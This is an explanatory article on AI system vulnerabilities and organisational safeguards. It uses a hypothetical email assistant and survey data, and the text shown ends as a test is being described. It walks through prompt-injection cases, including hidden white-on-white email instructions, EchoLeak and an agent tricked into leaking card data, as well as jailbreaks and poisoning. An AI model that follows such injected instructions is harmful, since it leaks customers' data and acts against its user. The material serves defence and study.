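# How organisations prevent vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems, and where their safeguards fall short

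## What counts as a vulnerability in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in live use, together with the instructions, data sources, tools, credentials and software around it. Organisations use such systems as chat assistants, as classifiers that sort mail or flag payments, and increasingly as agents, which choose and carry out steps through tools, for instance by sending mail or changing a record. Many of these systems are built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given.

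Most of a deployed AI system is ordinary software and has the usual software weaknesses. The system also has AI-specific weaknesses, mainly because anyone whose text reaches the model can influence what the system does. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that prevent, limit or detect the exploitation of these weaknesses. Which safeguards make sense depends on what counts as a vulnerability, and vendors, researchers and government agencies do not fully agree on the definition.

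### The parts and who controls them

A company might give its staff an email assistant that can read their mail and shared documents, look up customer records and send mail. The company might rent the model from an outside provider and build the rest of the assistant around it.

| Part | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A rented large language model | The provider, who can change or retire it |
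| System instructions | Standing text that goes to the model with every request ("You help staff with their mail...") | The company's developers |
| Retrieved documents | Incoming mail, shared files, customer records | Anyone who can write to a staff address; anyone with editing rights; customers, for what they enter about themselves |
| Memory | Notes kept between sessions, such as a person's preferences | The software writes them, out of conversations and mail |
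| Tools | Functions that search mail, look up a customer and send a message | The company's developers |
| Credentials | Keys that prove to the mail server and the database that the assistant may come in | The company's IT administrators |
| Hosting software | The program that assembles the text, calls the model and runs the tools | The company, and the makers of the libraries it uses |

The table simplifies who controls what. If the assistant saves a summary of a stranger's email to its memory, the stranger has written part of that memory, and the text remains there in later sessions.

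Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the working of an agent into one line:

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the record of every action so far and its result, and *M* is the memory, which includes the system instructions. The model *f* takes all three and produces the next action *a*, which is either a tool call or a message to the user. The hosting software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

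Suppose a staff member types "answer the customer who wrote about her late order". The model first outputs a call to the mail search. The software runs the search with its own credentials and adds the customer's email to the record. The model then outputs a call to look up her account, and the software adds the account's contents to the record too. Finally, the model outputs a call that sends the reply. By then it is working from text written by at least four parties: the developers, the staff member, the customer and whoever filled in the account.

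Siu and colleagues divide the sources of such text into authenticated ones, like logged-in users and the company's own processes, and unauthenticated ones, like web pages and outside files. Untrusted content is text, images or files from someone the owner does not control. The email assistant is built to read untrusted content, which arrives all day, and nothing in the formula separates that content from the developers' instructions.

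### A weakness that lets someone break a rule

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system break a security rule its owner intended it to follow. The CVE Program, which runs the standard numbering system for publicly known software flaws, uses the term similarly. Its glossary, as quoted by the vulnerability database VulDB, includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

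The word "implicit" matters a lot for AI systems. The company with the email assistant has written rules that customer data stays inside the company, except that customers may receive their own, and that employees see only the records their job requires. It also expects the assistant to take orders only from the employee using it, but probably never wrote this down, because earlier mail programs did not take orders from incoming mail.

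A limitation is something the model does badly regardless of who is using it. For example, an assistant may lose track of a forty-message exchange and summarise it wrongly. This becomes a security matter only if somebody can exploit it to get past a rule. A harmful output is content that is bad in itself, such as a draft reply that insults the customer. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in software that otherwise works as designed. Many misconfigurations are vulnerabilities, but the owner can usually fix them without waiting for a vendor. An incident is a specific event. A vulnerability can exist for years without causing an incident, and a model can cause one through ordinary error, without an attacker.

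How an organisation defines a vulnerability determines which researchers get paid and which flaws get repaired. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and mail, offering invited researchers between $250 and $30,000 for each qualifying flaw. Under the programme's rules, reports of invented or inaccurate content, attempts to extract the system instructions, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker typically earn nothing. Microsoft asked researchers to report offensive or wrong content under a separate category, "AI derived harm".

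Vendors also strongly influence what enters the public record. According to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers are suppliers numbering flaws in their own products. AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify, report and repair because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

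### Four hard cases

A stranger emails a staff member and hides an instruction in white text on a white background for the AI assistant to look up a customer and send the record to an outside address. The assistant does so. This is prompt injection, and here it exploits a vulnerability because an outsider has used the system to break the rule on customer data.

Researchers have shown the attack on real products. Adir Gruss, whose company Aim Security spent about three months examining Microsoft 365 Copilot, described one example to Fortune (2025). The attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, follows the instructions, pulls sensitive data out of internal files and then hides where the instructions came from. The user doesn't have to click on anything. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites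 this flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), as a leading example of the risks of agents.

A test by the security firm Zenity resembles the email assistant even more closely. Zenity built a replica of a customer-facing agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and got it to reveal customer data in reply to a single malicious email. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), which describes the test, warns that security researchers often overhype their findings. Although the target was a copy, the test shows that the design can fail in this way. It doesn't show how often live agents do.

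An email can contain instructions without being an attack. For example, an employee may email herself a to-do list and ask the assistant to work through it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an incident as an indirect prompt injection only if the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A filter that flags every email containing a command would block the to-do list as well as real attacks.

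**An invented fact that triggers a refund.** A customer asks for her money back after three months. The assistant falsely tells the accounts department that company policy allows returns for a hundred days, and the department pays. The company loses money and may well log an incident. Under the definition above, however, the invention itself is a limitation of the model rather than a vulnerability, because nobody used a weakness to break a rule.

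The invented policy becomes a vulnerability if a customer discovers that phrasing a complaint a certain way reliably produces it, because someone can then exploit it. The weakness lies as much in the accounts department, which pays on an unchecked message, as in the model. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a related case in which the company's researchers intended the loss from the start. They used a simple prompt injection to make an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0.

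Suppose an administrator gives an AI assistant a key that can read the whole customer database, and the software uses that key for every employee. A trainee can then get a director's client list simply by asking for it, without any trick or unusual behaviour by the model. This misconfiguration is also a vulnerability, of a very old kind.

It exposes a gap in formal treatments too. Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a graph, in which a link from user A to calendar A means that A may open that calendar, and they count a flow of information as a breach when it crosses a boundary in the graph. But if the administrator has granted the wrong link, the trainee's request will pass a check against the graph. The breach shows up only when the request is compared with the rule the owner meant to have, which is why the definition refers to what the owner meant.

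**Insecure code written by an AI tool.** One of the company's developers asks an AI coding tool to write the program that connects the assistant to the customer records. The code works but has a flaw that lets a user read the whole database. Once the company deploys the code, the connector has a vulnerability, just as it would if a person had written the same code. The coding tool's tendency to write such code is a limitation of the tool. It would become a vulnerability in the tool if an outsider could make the tool write insecure code, for example by planting instructions in a document that it reads while it works.

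### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is content that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The user can type it (direct injection), or it can be in material the model reads (indirect injection), in which case the attacker is whoever supplied that material. Chhabra and colleagues describe how models that accept images and sound can also pick up instructions hidden in them. They apply the term even to accidents, such as a badly worded request that overrides the system instructions, but an accident has no attacker, so it belongs with the limitations.

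The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website builds the command "find the customer named X" by replacing X with whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a name, a closing quotation mark and a second command, the database may treat the second command as an instruction instead of data, and run it too.

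Programmers have a thorough remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with a placeholder for a value, such as a user's name, and the database interprets the command without looking at the value. The remedy does not depend on recognising attacks, because the database treats the value only as data, even if it looks like a command.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. A model receives both as one sequence of tokens, the small chunks into which software cuts text, and predicts which token is likely to come next. If the developers write "the following is an email, do not obey it", that sentence becomes more tokens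 in the same sequence as the email, and it may or may not outweigh what the email contains. Researchers train models to prioritise instructions, mark out the data for them and build detectors for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. In the first case, the assistant had access to the customer database that the stranger lacked. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in his phrase, "inherently confusable".

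### Older attacks on models

Researchers had studied attacks on machine learning well before chat assistants, and several of the terms are still in use.

- A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. It overlaps with direct prompt injection, but a jailbreak defeats the limits set by the model's maker, whereas an injection typically defeats the purposes of whoever built the application.
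- **Poisoning** means planting material where a system will learn from it or look things up later. The target can be the data used to train a model, a store of documents or an agent's memory.
- **Evasion** means altering an input so that a classifier misjudges it, as when a spammer rewords a message until the mail filter lets it through.
- **Model inversion** means working backwards from a model's outputs to the data it learned from. If the company had tuned its model on old customer mail, an attacker might recover pieces of that mail through well-chosen questions.

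### The OWASP list as a map

The most widely used catalogue of these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, ranked mainly by a practitioner vote and partly, for the first time, by incident records. Good summaries of the categories include Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells application security tools.

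| | Category | Meaning | Place in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Incoming mail, shared files, staff requests |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | Customer records that turn up in replies |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | The sending tool and the credentials |
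| 4 | Supply chain | Someone tampers with or swaps a bought-in model, dataset or component | The rented model, the software libraries |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Planted material corrupts what a model learns | Old mail, if the company tunes a model on it |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model | The hosting software, the provider's bill |
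| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output shapes a decision or an action | The invented refund policy |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | System instructions, tool descriptions or internal policy text leak | The system instructions and tool list |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index that finds documents by meaning, using lists of numbers that stand for text | The search over shared documents |
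| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software accepts the model's output unchecked | A mail program that automatically loads a web address from a draft, and sends out data hidden in the address |

A single attack usually involves several categories. The theft of the customer record begins with category 1 and ends with category 2, and it requires category 3 in between. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) illustrates the middle step with a tool meant only to summarise mail, which does not need the ability to send it. If the tool can send mail, an attacker who gets an instruction into the mailbox can send it too, and if the tool does not run with the user's own permissions, the attacker can send mail as any user. Without a confirmation step, nobody sees the message before it is sent.

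Not every risk on OWASP's list is a vulnerability in the stricter sense. Misinformation is the clearest example, since OWASP ranks it seventh but Microsoft pays no bounty for inaccurate content. The two disagree less about the exposure of hidden context. According to the security firm TecnetOne, security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including injections that exposed its system instructions, and Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will find hidden context and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. If a company follows that advice, leaked instructions reveal little beyond hints for the next attack. The leak is serious if the company has made the mistake of putting a secret such as a database password there.

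OWASP keeps a second list, first published in December 2025, for agentic applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The email assistant's owner needs both lists because the assistant sends mail and has memory.

### A flaw to fix or a property to manage

Security people disagree on whether prompt injection is a defect that vendors should repair or a permanent property of language models that owners have to live with.

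Those who call prompt injection a defect can point to repairs. In August 2026 Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw found by researchers at the security firm Varonis, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). A specially built link made Copilot run an attacker's prompt without the user's consent and disclose data from connected applications. Microsoft also has a formal class for such attacks, "inference manipulation", which covers flaws that let someone steer a model's response to a single request without changing the model. Its 2026 bounty programme offered up to $8,000 for one. Those who call injection a defect can also argue that treating it as an inherent property of models gives vendors an easy reason to reject reports. Microsoft's bounty terms already allow something similar, because the types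 of vulnerability that typically earn no reward include those for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

The NCSC, in its technical argument, and now OWASP take the other side. David C warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase a malicious instruction in endlessly many ways. OWASP, in a passage that Invicti quotes, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, took the same position in OWASP's September announcement (2026). The worry is that an owner who expects a fix will give the assistant powers that only a fixed model should have.

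Part of the disagreement arises because "vulnerability" can mean either the model's tendency to follow text from the wrong author or a specific route from that text to damage in a particular product. Vendors can and do close these routes. The Varonis flaw depended on a link that started a prompt without asking, and a company can block such a link without changing how the model treats text. EchoLeak got a CVE number because it too was a specific route in a specific product. A patch is therefore good evidence that one attack no longer works, but very weak evidence about whether the next one will.

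David C is more careful about the model's readiness than his title suggests. He refers to "current" models and says there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate the problem as fully as SQL injection, but he does not prove that this is impossible. Someone may design a model with separate channels for instructions and data.

Even that might not be enough, because untrusted content often should influence what an assistant does. A parameterised query works because a customer's name should never determine which command runs, but a useful assistant should be able to act on an email that says "Please resend my invoice". Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which is routine clean-up in one context and sabotage in another, even though the words are identical. To tell the cases apart, a system would have to identify which inputs led to an action, where those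 inputs came from and what the user wanted. They present these as theoretical requirements and don't claim that anyone can meet them perfectly, because the information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

This seems the stronger reason to treat prompt injection as a risk to manage, at least for any assistant whose job is to act on what strangers write. David C says owners can estimate the risk by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst result would be. For the email assistant, the worst result is that an outsider can search the customer records and write to anyone from a company address. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a task if the organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards.

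## Which safeguards organisations use

Most evidence on how organisations protect their AI comes from surveys of security staff about their own employers. Researchers typically ask whether the organisation has a certain safeguard, and readers tend to infer more from a "yes" than the answer supports.

Suppose the company with the email assistant buys a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions. Its security manager can truthfully say that the company has a safeguard against prompt injection. But the company may also run a website chatbot and a coding tool for its developers, with no filter on either. Even in the email assistant, the filter may scan every message and still miss the stranger's white-on-white instruction. A survey can measure fairly well whether organisations have a safeguard. It is a poor way to measure how much the safeguard covers, and a worse way to measure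 whether it works, since managers rarely know how many attacks got through.

### Early studies and the UK survey

The first studies found few defences. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security person at each of 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health. Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. One security analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners recruited through the researchers' own contacts and online communities. Organisations had more defences if they had already faced attacks on their models or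 expected to become a target. Attacks may prompt organisations to build defences, or organisations with defences may notice more attacks. Both studies predate the spread of chat assistants, and neither sample was random.

The most dependable recent figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses of all sizes. It found that 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and asked only these businesses whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of AI. Of these businesses, 24% said yes, and 31% had no such practices and no plans for any. The main report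 describes another 38% as planning to introduce them, but the answer they chose was that they "may implement these in the next 12 months", according to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report.

The 24% is a share of the 31% of businesses that had adopted AI tools (21%), were adopting them (4%) or were only considering them (6%). Businesses still considering AI have little to protect yet, so the share among adopters may be higher. On the most favourable assumption, every business with security practices for AI had already adopted it. Since 24% of 31% is about 7.4% of all businesses, those practices would then cover about 35% of adopters (7.4 out of 21). Even then, roughly two-thirds of UK businesses using AI did not report any security practices specific to it.

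Two-thirds may overstate the share that had no protection. Among all the businesses in the survey, 73% restricted administrator and access rights to specific users. Such limits can also protect an AI system, but a respondent might not think of them as AI practices. The survey also counts a five-person shop with a ChatGPT account the same as a bank with a hundred AI agents, and DSIT notes that businesses with fewer than ten staff make up 81% of the total, excluding sole traders. Among large businesses, 45% had adopted AI, more than twice the average rate.

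### Inventories and shadow AI

To apply a safeguard everywhere, an organisation needs an inventory, which is a list of the AI systems, data and credentials in use. The entry for the email assistant would name the model and its provider, the mailboxes and databases it can read, the tools it can call, the keys it uses and the person responsible for it. If a key leaks, the company can look up which systems use it and replace the key. Many organisations lack even a general inventory that isn't specific to AI. DSIT found that 29% of businesses, and 70% of large ones, had written down their most critical data, systems or assets.

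Shadow AI means AI tools that people in an organisation use without the security team's knowledge or approval. An employee might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her private account. It is worse if she uses her own login to connect an unapproved scheduling assistant to her work mailbox, because any stranger who emails her can then send input to a model that reads her mail. The company cannot filter what reaches the assistant or withdraw its access, because the security team does not know it exists.

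An organisation's claim that its AI inventory is complete is weak evidence, because the people who compile an inventory can't see what they have missed. The Purple Book Community, a network of security leaders, surveyed more than 650 senior decision-makers for its *State of AI Risk Management 2026*. TechInformed reported that 86% claimed a complete AI inventory, and that 57% of those also admitted that their organisation had shadow AI (AI used without approval). About 49% of all respondents therefore said both. They may have meant that they had listed all the AI they had approved, which would be consistent but would leave out the systems that nobody has checked.

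The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a report sponsored by the vendor Backslash Security. Asked about obstacles to governing AI, 63% said they lacked a clear view of where their organisation runs AI models and what those models expose, up from 56% a year earlier. Security teams contribute to this themselves, since 39% said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

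Detailed policies may reduce shadow AI. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) summarises a survey of 209 security professionals that the technical publisher O'Reilly Media conducted in September 2026. Over half said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. Among respondents whose organisation had a comprehensive policy, 17% described such use as widespread, compared with 35% of those whose organisation had a basic one. The figure for organisations with no policy was close to 35%, which suggests that a basic policy has very little effect.

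The groups are small, however, and an organisation that writes a comprehensive policy probably also trains its staff and buys them decent tools. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly plausibly argues that the content of the policy matters because staff who don't know which tools are approved, or whether data may leave the company, use whatever gets the job done. Chris Cochran, a SANS vice president quoted by Bromiley, similarly argues against banning AI outright, which he says leads people to hide their use of it. He recommends that organisations name an owner, list their AI tools, write a one-page policy, brief the team and review the situation after 90 days.

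A clear policy can still fail. According to TechRound, the acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA uploaded documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT in mid-2025. The agency's monitoring flagged the uploads within a week, but the documents had already left the agency.

### Ordinary tools first

In July 2026 the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked colleagues across the field how their organisations secure AI, and over 300 responded. The respondents have probably thought about the subject more than most, so the results may make the field look better than it is. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that they relied most often on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls that organisations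 had built themselves. Specialised AI security products came last, which surprised Zeltser, given how many are on sale.

Starting with existing tools makes sense because much of an AI system is ordinary software. A mail gateway that blocks outgoing credit card numbers works whether an employee or the email assistant wrote the message. But these tools can miss misuse that looks like normal activity. When the assistant follows a stranger's instruction to look up a customer, the database log shows a valid key reading a customer record, as it does hundreds of times a day.

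Zeltser and Yu also asked which AI assets had dedicated controls, meaning controls set up for that asset in particular. Three parts that agents depend on were the least likely to have any:

- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to its tools and data
- the runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved content and memory the agent works from
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it acts with

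In the email assistant, these are the hosting software, the incoming mail and stored notes, and the keys to the mail server and customer database. The white-on-white attack needs all three, because the instruction arrives as runtime data and the software then carries it out with the assistant's credentials. Respondents seem aware of the problem, since they most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worries.

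A part without a dedicated control may still have some protection from a general one. For example, a company's usual system for managing passwords and keys may well cover the assistant's credentials. But it's harder to think of an ordinary tool that checks whether a retrieved email contains instructions for a model. The finding is therefore probably more worrying for runtime data than for identities.

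### AI-written code and confidence in the tools

Zeltser and Yu's respondents reported having AI-written code more often than any other AI asset. Fewer than half of the organisations with such code had a dedicated control for it, and almost no respondents named it as their main worry. Zeltser suggests that they either trust their existing code scanners to handle it or haven't given it much thought. Trusting the scanners is reasonable as long as the code passes through them, but employees outside engineering now write programs with AI too, often without the checks that developers' code goes through.

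TechInformed reports that 83% of security leaders in the Purple Book survey said their existing tools effectively detect vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, while seven in ten organisations had confirmed or suspected vulnerabilities from such code in live systems. Among organisations with confirmed vulnerabilities, 92% still said their tools work.

The two answers are compatible, although the Purple Book Community calls this a "Confidence Gap". An organisation whose scanner finds a flaw in live code has detected it, and an organisation with no scanner would have fewer confirmed flaws to report. The community's better criticism is that organisations often detect flaws after deployment, when attackers can already use them. The figures don't separate suspected flaws from confirmed ones or trivial flaws from serious ones, and the survey had no comparison with human-written code. The community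 describes its findings as directional indicators based on self-reported beliefs.

### Who is accountable

Someone in the organisation needs the authority to require safeguards. For the email assistant, the developers write the instructions, the IT administrators issue the keys and the sales department may have requested the assistant. If a researcher reports that a single email can extract customer data, somebody has to decide whether to switch the assistant off, and each group could assume that another will decide.

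In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. Respondents in this undecided group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser notes that the group is small, and it would be roughly 40 people. Naming an owner may lead to controls, but another possible explanation is that organisations new to AI have neither an owner nor controls.

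Other surveys show the same lack of agreement about who is responsible for AI risk. The security vendor Check Point found that 44% of organisations named the CISO or security team as primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40% a cross-functional committee and 36% IT leadership, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds*. These figures total 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one "primary" owner. From May to July 2026, the consultancy PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. It found that a third of companies had created dedicated AI roles such as a chief AI officer, while others gave AI risk to the technology function or the CISO, as summarised in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026).

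Ownership matters more for agents, because an agent keeps its access after the person who set it up has moved on. Help Net Security reports that when O'Reilly asked about the risks of agents, the top worry was that they had excessive permissions or no clear owner.

### Executives are surer than practitioners

People who work directly with AI security tend to be less confident about it than executives. The security vendor Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US in 2026 and published the results in a paid press release on TechRound. In the US, 29% of executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

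The press release describes this as a divide within the same organisations, but unless Heimdal matched executives and practitioners by employer, its figures only compare the two groups overall. Neither group was very confident, and the UK gap is modest.

SANS asked leaders and practitioners an identically worded question, and 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk management programme. Bromiley treats the 14-point gap as a real difference in perception. However, only 57 leaders answered, so their figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way even if they were a random sample. The gap is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. If the gap is real, leaders may know of programmes that have not reached their staff, or the two groups may mean different things by "formal".

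One Heimdal finding suggests that practitioners' doubts come from better information. Among UK teams with full visibility into AI use, 56% named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. If this pattern holds generally, an organisation that worries little about its AI may not be monitoring it. But teams that already worry about leaks may also be more likely to pay for better visibility.

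In a PwC survey of security and technology executives, half put attacks on AI systems among their top five preparedness gaps, a larger share than for any other threat on the list, Markovic reports. This ranking doesn't measure how unprepared the companies are in absolute terms, because even a company with excellent defences everywhere would have five weakest areas.

Security professionals seem much less worried about prompt injection. Only 11% of O'Reilly's respondents were concerned about it, even though it tops the OWASP list. Loukides considers 11% too low, citing a study in which about one in a hundred résumés contained hidden text designed to fool an AI system. At that rate, a company that uses AI to screen a few thousand applications a year would receive dozens of résumés with such text.

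### Common and rare safeguards

General-purpose security tools are probably the most common protection for AI systems, going by Zeltser and Yu's ranking. Among AI-specific measures, written policies are widespread and testing is much rarer. The table adds two surveys to those above. The first is a survey of 113 CISOs by the advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) describes this survey, and IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* gives the figures on policy and testing. In the second, NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, asked CISOs which controls they use. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports the results. The table also includes a figure on enforcement from Check Point's survey.

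| Safeguard | Share that report it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules or policy for AI | Nearly 75% | O'Reilly, in Help Net Security |
| | 66% | IANS |
| | 45% | Check Point, in TechInformed |
| AI-specific checks on suppliers | 69% | SANS, in Bromiley |
| Monitoring of what agents do | 42% | NeuralTrust, in SecurityInfoWatch |
| Access control for agents | 38% | NeuralTrust |
| Formal AI risk programme | 36% | SANS practitioners |
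| Tools that stop sensitive data from leaving | 31% | NeuralTrust |
| Security testing of AI systems | 30% | SANS practitioners, as part of their governance work |
| | 29% at most | IANS, where 71% had not tested at all |
| | 19% | NeuralTrust, for testing with simulated attacks |
| Checks on the AI supply chain | 16% | NeuralTrust |
| A policy that the organisation enforces and audits | 14% | Check Point |

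The order is only approximate, because the surveys differ in whom they asked and how. The figures within NeuralTrust's survey are easier to compare, and they show that controls companies already use for other software are more common than those that require knowledge of AI. A quarter of the organisations in that survey had no AI-specific control.

The wording of a survey question can change the result a great deal. Check Point found that 45% of organisations had a documented AI security policy but only 14% actively enforced and audited it. In the same pool where 69% reported supplier checks, 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, so at least 16% must do both. Bromiley concludes that many of the assessments are form-filling. A company might also examine its small suppliers and trust the large ones. That would be less careless, but it would still leave a gap if the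 company's assistant runs on a large supplier's model.

Most of these surveys also come from companies with something to sell. Netskope (2026), a security vendor that surveyed 1,253 professionals, names "continuous visibility into all AI activity" as a priority and sells products that provide visibility. The numbers can still be accurate, but the sponsor chooses the questions and the headline. A large sample also doesn't help much if it is unrepresentative. DSIT's technical report points out that many other cyber security surveys cover only larger organisations with specialist staff, or collect answers only online. Even in DSIT's own survey, respondents may give answers that make their organisation look good.

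### From firms to systems

A control that most firms report having may still cover only a minority of their AI systems. In an invented example, ten firms each run ten listed AI systems, and eight of the firms apply a certain control to three systems each. In a survey, 80% of firms would report having the control, but it would cover only 24 of the 100 listed systems. If each firm also has five shadow AI tools that it doesn't know about, the control covers 24 of 150 systems, or 16%. If it stops half of the attacks on the systems it covers, and attacks fall evenly on all systems, it stops 8% of attacks.

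The share of firms with a safeguard can also understate the share of AI systems it protects. Suppose nine small firms have one unprotected AI tool each, while a bank protects all of its 200 systems. Only one firm in ten has the safeguard, but it covers 96% of the systems. This matters for the UK figures because large businesses use AI more often, and nearly every security control that DSIT asked about is more common among them. The share of AI systems with some protection could therefore be higher than 24%.

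PwC's data come a little closer to measuring coverage. Markovic reports that the average company had put three of seven data risk measures in place across the whole organisation, and that only about half of companies had implemented data classification, the basic step of identifying sensitive data. Without it, the owner of the email assistant can't easily tell which shared folders the assistant shouldn't access. But PwC still counted companies rather than AI systems, and relied on what leaders said. To measure coverage directly, researchers would have to sample AI systems, including unapproved ones, and check each for the control.

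## Testing and red teaming

Security testing was one of the less common safeguards in those surveys. Many organisations still test generative AI applications without a fixed procedure, according to a Check Point survey that Help Net Security summarises in *Companies built AI into core systems before figuring out how to govern*. Testing can range from one developer trying offensive prompts for an afternoon to specialists attacking a system for six months.

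### Five activities that people call testing

| Activity | What it involves | On the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Working out, usually on paper, who might attack a system, what they want and which routes they could take | The company notes that anyone who can write to a staff address can put text in front of the model |
| Automated scanning | A program runs a stored collection of known attacks, or checks for known flaws | A tool sends 2,000 stock injection phrases overnight |
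| Benchmarking | Running a fixed set of prompts with fixed scoring, so that results are comparable | The company tries two rented models on the same 500 malicious emails before choosing one |
| Penetration testing | Experts try to break into an agreed part of the system within an agreed time | Two testers get a week to extract a customer record |
| Red teaming | Testers play a particular attacker and pursue that attacker's goal by any permitted route, including staff and procedures | The testers act as a competitor who wants the client list, and may phone the help desk as well as send mail |

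Threat modelling comes before testing and determines what the testers should look for. Scans and benchmarks are cheap enough to run every night, but they include only attacks somebody has already written down. Penetration testers and red teams can invent new attacks, which is the main reason to pay for them.

In AI, people use "red teaming" for almost all of this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks by method. In 20, people wrote the attacks and judged the results by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI models. Another 14 used programs that alter a prompt until it works, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of rarer languages. The papers had no common definition of red teaming, so a buyer who sees a product advertised as "red-teamed" still needs to ask who attacked what,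 and for how long.

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. The Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and American military planners later used red for the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI red teaming has lost much of its original purpose, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. Today's testers mostly look for flaws in finished models. A red team in the older sense would have met the email assistant's developers before they wrote any code, and might have asked whether the assistant should be able to send mail.

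### One test of the email assistant

Suppose the company tests the email assistant before giving it to all staff. It sets up a copy with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, fills the customer database with invented people, and gives the testers an email address outside the company.

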